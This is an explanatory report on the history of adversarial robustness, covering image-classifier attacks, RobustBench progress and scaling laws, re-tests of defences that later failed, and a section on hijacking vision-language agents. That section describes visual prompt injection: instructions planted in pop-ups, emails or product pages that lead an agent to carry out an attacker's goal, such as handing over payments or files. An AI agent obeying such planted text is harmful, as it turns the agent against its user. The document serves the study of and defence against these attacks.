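# What the history of adversarial robustness predicts for securing vision-language agents

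## Adversarial examples, prompt injection and hijacked agents

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct answers on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Since 2013, researchers have known that a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier choose the wrong category, and many have been trying to prevent this ever since.

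The same concern now extends to vision-language agents. These AI systems read images and text, such as screenshots and web pages, and take actions for a user, like booking a hotel or sending an email. Fooling an agent may get an attacker a payment or a file instead of just the wrong label a classifier would give. Agents are new, so a natural place to look for a forecast is the record for classifiers, which covers more than a decade.

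### How small changes fool a classifier

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. In their best-known demonstration, they altered randomly chosen pictures, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one shown in the paper as an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

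Random noise does much less harm than deliberate changes. A network still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time when noise made them hardly readable to people. Deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also found that changes computed for one network often fooled others, causing error rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it against another.

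*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of adversarial examples that can be illustrated with simple arithmetic. An invented classifier takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and one cat picture scores 0.6.

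The attacker may move each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. Lowering a value that has a positive weight by that amount, or raising one that has a negative weight, reduces the score by about 0.0003. Doing this to all 3,072 values reduces the score by 0.96, as long as none runs into the limits of 0 and 1. The score then drops from 0.6 to −0.36, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". If the attacker had chosen each direction at random, the changes would mostly have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by 0.017.

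In general, the shift is ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change per value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The shift grows with the size of the image, even if the change to each pixel stays the same.

A neural network is not a simple sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes the altered image x̃ in one step:

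x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how the loss changes with each pixel value. The method uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε at 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, a simple classifier of handwritten digits got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits. On photographs, moving each value by 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

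It is clearer that deep networks have this weakness than why they have it. The explanation assumes that a network is close to linear around an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is evidence that the problem has lasted.

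### Budgets, attackers and scores

An attacker with no limits could replace the cat with a dog, so any test needs a rule about what counts as an attack. The usual rule is a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to an input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the standard public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lets an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Both budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

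Real attackers are not bound by such limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) called these limits a highly restricted model of real threats, but defended their use because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Passing the test is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient.

Evaluators must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient above. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs, or build the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century, because a defence that works only while its design stays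 secret is a poor one.

Testers fix a static attack in advance and reuse it unchanged against every defence, whereas an attacker designs or refines an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence it faces. The two can give very different results, because some defences only scramble the gradient. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but the harmful inputs still exist and an attacker can look for them another way. Carlini and colleagues considered tests with static attacks alone "of very limited utility".

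Two scores summarize the results. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Croce and colleagues explain that this is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since computing the exact worst case is intractable and a better attack may always be found. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and provably still would after any change within the budget. Some methods, including the one in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), give a guarantee with stated confidence instead of a proof.

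Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. Attacks then change its answer on 40 of those, and a proof shows that no allowed perturbation can change it on 30 of the others. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%, its certified accuracy is 30%, and its true robust accuracy is between the two.

### Training against the attacker

The obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step method and cut a digit classifier's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they measured the gain against the same kind of attack they had used in training.

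Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the remedy into a general method by writing it as a contest between two players:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker (the inner player) picks the change δ from the allowed set S that maximizes the loss L. The trainer (the outer player) picks the weights θ that minimize this worst loss, averaged (E) over the training images. If the trainer could bring the worst loss close to zero, no attack within S would work.

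Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. This attack repeats small gradient-sign steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one. Each training step attacks a batch of images, then updates the weights on the results. Networks trained against the one-step method at a large budget showed no robustness to this stronger attack. The network trained against the stronger attack did much better, but how much better depends on the attacker. All the figures below are for a single CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255.

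| Attack | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign, 1 step | White-box | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | White-box | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | White-box | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | Black-box | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images | Black-box | 86.0% |

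The robust accuracy is 45.8%, but a developer who reported only the last row could have called the problem solved. Training for robustness also lowered accuracy on clean images, where the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

### Agents and the two ways to hijack them

Unlike a classifier, which answers once, an agent works in a loop, which OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) divides into perception, reasoning and action. The system takes a screenshot, and the model reasons about what to do next given the task and its earlier steps, then clicks, scrolls or types. A new screenshot shows the result, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the task complete or needs the user's input. In the version that Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents for developers, the model only requests each action. The developer's program carries it out and returns the result, so the developer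 can add a check before any action runs.

Researchers divide agents into computer-use and browser-use agents but differ on how to define them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by what the agent sees. A computer-use agent gets only the screenshot and clicks at coordinates, while a browser-use agent also gets a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields and picks from it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* likewise works through page structure as well as screenshots.

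*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) defines a computer-use agent as one that controls the whole machine, including its files, and a browser-use agent as one that controls only a browser. OpenAI's system worked from raw pixels, but *VPI-Bench* counts it as a browser-use agent because it could act only on the web. The two papers' rates for "computer-use agents" therefore cover different groups of agents.

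Either kind of agent takes in material that its user did not write. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) distinguishes the prompt, which comes from a trusted party, from the data, which may come from anyone. A language model receives both as one stream of input. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that an attacker can exploit this remotely by placing text where the system is likely to retrieve it. In a prompt injection, instructions are planted in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack is a visual prompt injection when the agent sees the instructions on a screen or in an image. An agent is hijacked when it carries out an attacker's goal instead of its user's.

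Attackers can hijack an agent in two ways. One is to optimize pixels, a technique that descends directly from the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes a faint pattern that pushes the model towards a chosen action, and adds it to an image on the page or to a confined area such as an advertisement slot. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) apply the perturbation budget to this setting unchanged and note that the part of the model that processes images can inherit the weaknesses of ordinary classifiers. These attacks often need white-box access or a similar model to practise on.

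The other route is to plant instructions in a pop-up, an email, a chat message or a product page. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows neither the user's task nor the agent's design, and leaves the text where agents will come across it. A person would usually notice it, but the user has handed over the task and is not watching. Zhang and colleagues made pop-ups whose text looks as harmless as an ordinary website notice. The danger is where the button leads, which a screenshot does not show. No perturbation budget applies to planted instructions, because the attacker is adding content and does not need to hide it in the pixels. Some attacks fall between the two routes, such as text that is too faint for people to read but that a model can still make out.

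A hijacked agent can do more damage than a fooled chatbot because it has more power. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) points to memory that lasts between sessions and to tools such as file systems and payment services. It adds that a series of steps can cause harm even if the agent had permission to take each one. Developers train models to resist hijacking and also place safeguards around them, such as filters on inputs or blocks on actions. Anthropic does both. Its classifiers scan screenshots for likely injections and prompt the model to check whether an instruction came from the user. The company still warns developers that instructions on webpages or in images might override their own.

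### Counting hijacks

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. It is commonly measured per attempt or per scenario, and the two rates can differ several-fold on the same data. Suppose testers build 10 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and try 10 attacks in each. Eight of the 100 attempts succeed, spread across four scenarios. The success rate is 8% per attempt and 40% per scenario, counting a scenario as a success if at least one attack in it succeeds.

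Neither figure can be calculated from the other without further information. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten tries would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, of scenarios. The per-scenario rate in the example is lower because the successes cluster in a few vulnerable scenarios. The per-attempt rate suits an attacker who gets one try at each agent, while the per-scenario rate is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve. Zhang and colleagues allow up to ten rounds of refinement on each page, so their results are comparable to the per-scenario figures, whereas Cao and colleagues count each of 306 test cases once.

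Papers also define a successful attack differently. Cao and colleagues report separately how often an agent attempted the malicious task and how often it completed it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between landing on the attacker's page, interacting with it, and finishing the attacker's task. A study that counts the first click as a success will report a higher rate than one that requires a stolen password, even if the agents behave identically.

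### The forecasting question

Predictions in this field have a mixed record. Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach". Two years later Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, reported that others quickly showed most proposed defences to be wrong. The stakes are higher for agents, where the question is how fast hijack rates will fall and when, if ever, they will be low enough to let an agent work unsupervised with content from strangers.

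Three records of image classifiers bear on the answer:

- leaderboard scores, which track the best robust accuracy at a fixed budget;
- the fate of published defences once stronger attackers tried them;
- certified accuracy, which no later attack can take back where it rests on a proof.

Such records can be compared by halving time, the time an error rate or attack success rate takes to fall by half. An attack success rate that drops from 40% to 10% in a year has halved twice, so its halving time is six months. For a classifier, the error rate is 100% minus robust accuracy. The starting point is Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network, which had an error rate of 54.2%. One halving would bring that to about 27%.

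## Leaderboard scores since 2017 and their predicted ceiling

Halving the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network took almost seven years. Under today's standard attack, that network misclassifies 56.0% of CIFAR-10 images, while the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies 26.3%. The best network dates from 2024, and none has beaten it since.

### How RobustBench scores a classifier

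Croce and colleagues built RobustBench because published robustness figures were hard to compare. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared, and teams usually chose the attacks that tested their own defences. A weak attack makes any defence look good. RobustBench's maintainers instead test every CIFAR-10 entry themselves, using the same 10,000 test images, the same perturbation limit of 8/255 and the same set of attacks with full access to the model.

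The fixed budget makes scores from different years comparable. A larger budget lowers any model's score, so 60% at 8/255 is a better result than 60% at 4/255. RobustBench also tests old models with current attacks. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% with their own attack, but their RobustBench entry scores 44.04%. The table also includes a network with ordinary training, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

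Croce and colleagues exclude from the leaderboard classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem for each prediction. Such designs often make standard attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool. They acknowledge that this rule could keep a good defence off the leaderboard. They also mark entries trained on extra photographs, because extra data gives a clear advantage.

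The ranking uses a second column, which gives the lowest score that any attack has produced, including attacks by outsiders. A 2024 method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% in the standard test but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it, so it ranks second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, still calls it the most robust model, based on the higher score.

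### What AutoAttack runs

The standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to need no tuning by the person who runs it. It consists of four attacks:

- projected gradient descent on the usual loss, with automatic step sizes;
- the same method on a different loss, aimed at several wrong labels in turn;
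- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients and may query the model 5,000 times per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that survived the ones before it. An image counts towards robust accuracy if all four fail.

AutoAttack's first two attacks fix weaknesses in the version that Mądry and colleagues used, where the tester chooses a fixed step size and a poor choice makes the model look stronger than it is. AutoAttack's versions start with large steps and check progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and restart from the best image so far.

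The second weakness is in the loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can have this effect without changing a single answer. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

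DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_i is the network's score for category i, y is the correct category, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct category's score minus the highest score among the other categories. Any constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out. The value is positive when the network's answer is wrong.

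Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and, for all but two, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. It computes new images for each model but uses the same procedure against every defence, so RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders.

### From 44% to 74%

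The table follows the main records on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, using the lowest known score for each model.

| Published | Robust accuracy | Error rate | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 44.04% | 55.96% | Training against projected gradient descent |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 40.47% | Extra unlabelled photographs |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | 34.13% | Larger network, extra photographs |
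| March 2021 | 66.56% | 33.44% | Better ways of varying the training images |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 28.93% | 50 million synthetic images, adjusted architecture |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 26.29% | 300 million synthetic images, better balance of model size and data |

Training data made the largest difference. RobustBench lists two versions of the large network from October 2020 with the same architecture. The version trained only on CIFAR-10 scores 57.14%, and the one that also used extra photographs scores 65.87%. A year later, some of the same researchers matched the higher score without extra photographs, reaching 66.10% with the same architecture by training on 100 million images from a generative model.

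Larger networks also scored higher, but the gains shrank as the networks grew. With those 100 million images, a small network scored 58.50%, a medium one 63.38% and the large one 66.10%. In a separate set of entries with one million synthetic images, making the large network 50% deeper added less than half a point. The adjusted architecture of 2023 added about as much, raising the record from 70.69% to 71.07%.

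Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the latest record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They found that earlier record-setting networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A network with 79 million weights beat a 2023 model with 267 million by about one point, using the same computing power for training. Their largest training run added another two points.

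This network was still first on RobustBench in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first, and none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's July survey is newer than 2024. A leaderboard covers only the models that researchers submit, so an unlisted model may be better. Progress on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, stopped even earlier. The top RobustBench score on it is 42.66%, from a 2023 paper.

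### The rate of progress

If an error rate falls from E₀ to E₁ in t years, its halving time is

t × ln 2 / ln(E₀ / E₁).

From June 2017 to April 2024 is 6.8 years, so the CIFAR-10 record gives

6.8 × 0.693 / ln(55.96 / 26.29) = 6.2 years.

Progress slowed during the period this average covers. Between June 2017 and October 2020, the error rate fell by 22 points, a halving time of 4.7 years. Over the next three and a half years, it fell by 8 points, a halving time of 9.3 years. If the 2024 record still stands in December 2026, the average halving time since June 2017 will lengthen to 8.7 years.

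Robust error also includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. A better measure for comparison with agents is the attack success rate per image, meaning the share of correctly classified images that an attack causes the network to misclassify. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87.14% of unaltered images correctly and 44.04% under attack, so attacks succeeded on 49% of the images it had right. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, the figure is 21%. At that pace, the rate halves every 5.6 years.

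Ordinary accuracy improved much faster. Wide residual networks, the design behind most entries on the leaderboard, misclassified about 4.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images in 2016. According to Bunzel, the best classifier of 2019 misclassified 0.63%. That is a halving time of just over a year. Ordinary error has hardly changed since, but only because so little is left. The best figure is 0.50%, about a fiftieth of the best robust error.

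Robust models still have the lower accuracy on unaltered images that Mądry and colleagues found. The 2024 record-holder misclassifies 6.3% of these images, more than twelve times the error rate of the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel found such a gap in every group of robust models. On CIFAR-10, robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

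ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, has a shorter and more erratic record. In September 2022, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported a score of 47.60%. A month later, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* presented a lower score, 38.61%, as a new state of the art, which shows how easily researchers lose track of the best result. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), 11.4 points above the previous record.

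They did it with a larger model and more data. Their model had a billion weights, compared with about 200 million in the largest earlier models. They trained it on more than a billion captioned images from the web, compared with about 1.3 million images in ImageNet. To limit computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then finished with a short phase at full resolution with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller model, shrinking the images cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points.

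ImageNet error fell from 52.4% to 29.0% between September 2022 and June 2024, halving about every two years, three times as fast as on CIFAR-10. But about half of the gain came from one project that used roughly a thousand times more images than ImageNet contains, and another thousandfold increase would require a trillion images. The ImageNet result is good evidence that a large investment can produce a sudden jump, but it only weakly supports the idea that error will halve steadily every two years.

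### What further points would cost

Larger networks and more data produced most of the gains. Two groups have used scaling laws to predict how much more improvement further scaling can bring. These laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict performance from model size, data or computing power. Computing power here means the total number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOPs).

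Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, losses, attack steps and amounts of synthetic data. They took the best network at each level of computing power and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computing power multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, so a network at 60% would gain 1.4 points. Going from 60% to 70% would take (70/60)^100, or about five million, times the computing power. This estimate is sensitive to rounding in the exponent, which was published to only one significant digit. If the exponent were 0.015, the same gain would take about 30,000 times the computing power.

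The curve describes what happens when developers use more computing power with roughly the same training method. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic images, and their best network reached 60.14%. Other researchers had passed 70% earlier in 2023 by using 50 million. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that accuracy rose faster with computing power when they added synthetic data. They also had trouble reproducing a network with a published score of 63.58%. Their version reached 59.92%, although they followed the original set-up and checked their code. That gap is larger than most individual advances on the leaderboard since 2021.

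Bartoldson and colleagues included the amount and quality of the data in their formula, which they based on more than 200 training runs. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where L is the loss under attack, N the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The third, 0.48, remains however much a developer spends. They converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks:

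robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

With unlimited weights and images, L is 0.48 and accuracy is 0.90. This is the predicted plateau.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, far more than the 6 × N × D usual for language models. One reason is that a network needs many operations for each weight as it scans an image, and another is that every training step includes a ten-step attack, which makes it about nine times as expensive as an ordinary step. Choosing the best N and D for each level of computing power gives these predictions:

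| Training operations | Predicted robust accuracy with perfect data |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 78% |
| 10²² | 81% |
| 10²³ | 83% |
| 10²⁴ | 84% |
| 10²⁵ | 86% |
| 10³⁰ | 89% |

The record-holder used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations and scored 73.71%. Its score is below the one in the first row partly because its synthetic images were imperfect and partly because the formula assumes an attack about one point weaker than AutoAttack. Each tenfold increase in operations removes roughly a quarter of the remaining gap to the plateau, so halving the gap takes about 370 times as many operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

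The formula correctly predicted losses for two datasets left out of the fit, and it led Bartoldson and colleagues to a more efficient network and a new record. But none of their networks scored much above 74%, so the last 16 points up to the predicted plateau are extrapolation. A different formula they fitted to the same kind of data has a constant of 0.52, which corresponds to a plateau near 87%. With the synthetic images they actually had, the plateau would be about 84%. These figures all assume the same training method and family of networks, and a better method could change the constants.

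### Why people do not score 100% either

The plateau could be due to a flaw in the formula or a limit of the networks, but Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether the images themselves could explain it. They showed the 2,629 altered images that fooled their best network to three members of their own team and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that could read images. Each labelled every image and marked each label as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

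On average, the people got about 64% of the altered images right. Assuming they would also have recognized the 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall score would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%. The people did about 25% better on the unaltered versions, so the attack made the images harder for them too.

Some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants chose the same wrong category as the network. One image labelled "horse", for example, had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images had become too unclear to recognize.

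A classifier that answers "dog" for such a picture agrees with a person, but the benchmark counts the answer as wrong. The scoring rule assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label. At 8/255 on 32-by-32-pixel images, that assumption fails for about 7% of the test set when the attacker targets a strong network. The ceiling is therefore partly due to the benchmark. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human score rose to 96.46%.

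The share of invalid images depends on the network under attack. An attacker can fool a fragile network with a pattern that means nothing to people, but fooling a robust one requires changing what the picture appears to show. Attacks on more robust networks may therefore produce more invalid images, which would flatten the score even while the networks continued to improve.

The human test used three colleagues who already knew the dataset, a poor sample of human vision. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered pictures, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The 90.46% figure measures how well people cope with changes designed to fool a network rather than people. Its close match with the plateau may be partly luck. Still, perfect robust accuracy is clearly impossible under this rule, and the network remains well behind people on the valid images.

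The ceiling also affects the halving time. If 10 points of error can never be removed, the removable error fell from 46.0 points in 2017 to 16.3 in 2024, halving every 4.5 years instead of every 6.2. Progress looks somewhat faster by this measure, but it still stops in 2024 with removable error left.

### Is RobustBench a fair proxy?

Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) that the leaderboard is a poor guide to practical security, for two reasons. First, changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong. Simple detectors, and even people, could spot images altered by AutoAttack almost every time, while other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect. Second, results on tiny images do not carry over well to larger ones, where the changes are even easier to detect.

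Croce and colleagues had already conceded part of this, calling robustness to small pixel changes "necessary but not sufficient". Their benchmark measures whether a classifier resists an attack on its own, whereas a detector is an extra safeguard that an attacker who knows about it can also try to fool. A leaderboard for complete systems would be useful, but it could not use one standard test because each system would need its own attack. The ImageNet series partly addresses the concern about image size, since robust accuracy there also remains far below ordinary accuracy.

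For forecasting, the benchmark makes defense too easy by limiting attackers to small pixel changes and too hard by giving them the model's weights. A score of 74% therefore does not mean that 26% of real attacks would succeed. The trend in scores is more informative than their level, because the test stayed the same while researchers kept trying to raise them.

### Computing power in language models

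Agents run on language models, and both attackers and defenders of these models can also get better results by using more computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at the safety research organization FAR.AI, measured these gains by attacking models with between a few million and 14 billion weights, mainly on text-classification tasks. Larger models were not consistently harder to fool unless they had trained on attacks. With such training, larger models learned from fewer examples, though each example took more computing power to process.

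Attackers' success rate rose smoothly with the computing power they used, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. In every model studied, extra computing power helped attackers more than it helped defenders who used it for adversarial training. Extrapolating the curves suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage with much larger models.

Defenders can also use more computing power while the model is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more time to reason before replying, without training them against the attacks. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time grew. The extra computing power improved robustness far more than extra training has on CIFAR-10.

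However, longer reasoning helped less when it was unclear whether a request broke the rules, since more thought does not settle an ambiguous rule. Attackers could also target the reasoning itself, for example by getting the model to cut it short. These results come from a developer's tests of its own models, with a limited set of attacks. Even so, longer reasoning gives language models an option that the networks on RobustBench lack, since those do the same amount of computation for every image.

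## How published defences fared under stronger attacks

Outside the leaderboard, robustness claims usually rest on the developers' own tests, and other researchers have overturned many of the results. Predicting a defence's robustness from a new claim requires knowing how often such claims hold up and how much robustness remains when they don't.

### Four batches of re-tests

Researchers re-tested published defences in four batches between 2017 and 2020. The first batch were detectors, which try to spot adversarial examples and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose them, and evaded them all. Six did much worse than believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. One detector had caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack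 that ignored the detector, the best copy Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and also rejected 28% of ordinary images. An attack designed for that detector then defeated it completely, with changes still too small to see.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested all nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose developers claimed they resisted white-box attackers but offered no proof. The attacks defeated six completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, kept roughly the accuracy their developers had reported.

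In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences. All thirteen lost much of their claimed accuracy, even though nearly all developers were using adaptive attacks by 2020, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Developers had often reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. When Tramèr and colleagues sent the developers their results, every group acknowledged that the new attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

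The fourth batch of results comes from Croce and Hein, who ran AutoAttack on models from 35 papers. The largest comparable group is 25 CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Sixteen scored within six percentage points of their published robust accuracy, and nine lost between 11 and 40 points.

| Re-test | Defences | How chosen | Outcome | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
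| Carlini and Wagner, May 2017 | 10 detectors | First seven papers on detection | All evaded | One to five months for most |
| Athalye and colleagues, February 2018 | 9 | All unproven white-box claims at one conference | 6 defeated, 1 partly | Before the conference met |
| Tramèr and colleagues, February 2020 | 13 | One example of each of several ideas | All weakened, most to the level of no defence | Weeks to about two years |
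| Croce and Hein, March 2020 | 25 CIFAR-10 models | Recent conference papers with usable models or code | 9 lost more than 10 points | Mostly within about a year |

The last column shows the time until someone published a break, which may be much longer than an attacker would need. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that Athalye and colleagues presented their attacks at a conference held only three months after the one that had accepted the defences.

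The next table compares claimed and remaining accuracy for some of the defences. The budget is about 8/255 in every row.

| Defence | Images | Claimed | Left | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
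| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | CIFAR-10 | 57% | Under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled photographs | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 59.5% | Croce and Hein |

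### Why the first tests misled

Most of the failed defences had only made the gradient unreliable. Athalye and colleagues found three ways this happens. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, whose output does not change smoothly. Others behave randomly, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A third group passes the image through so many steps that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

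Attackers can get around all three. They can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, average the gradient over many random runs, or rewrite the problem to avoid the long computation. The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack on all their random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over those choices and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

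The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately scrambles the gradient. It keeps only the largest signals in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can switch many signals on or off. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, which smoothed out the jumps. Under this attack, the network was far less robust than one with adversarial training alone.

Testing with static attacks caused other errors, because a detector can rely on features specific to one attack. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that flagged unusual statistical patterns in a dataset of handwritten digits. The patterns came from the borders of the images, which are nearly always black in that dataset and which the known attacks happened to change. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the borders unchanged, and the patterns did not appear on CIFAR-10.

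Some testers also stopped their attacks too soon. One team, whose defence trains several networks to disagree with each other, ran its main attacks for only ten steps. The k-winners-take-all team used 20 to 40 steps and did not restart from different points, although restarts alone often lower accuracy by ten points or more. Carlini and Wagner nearly made a similar mistake with a detector that randomly switches off parts of the network. The detector still caught 60% of altered images in their first attack, but after they changed the loss, 98% of attacks succeeded.

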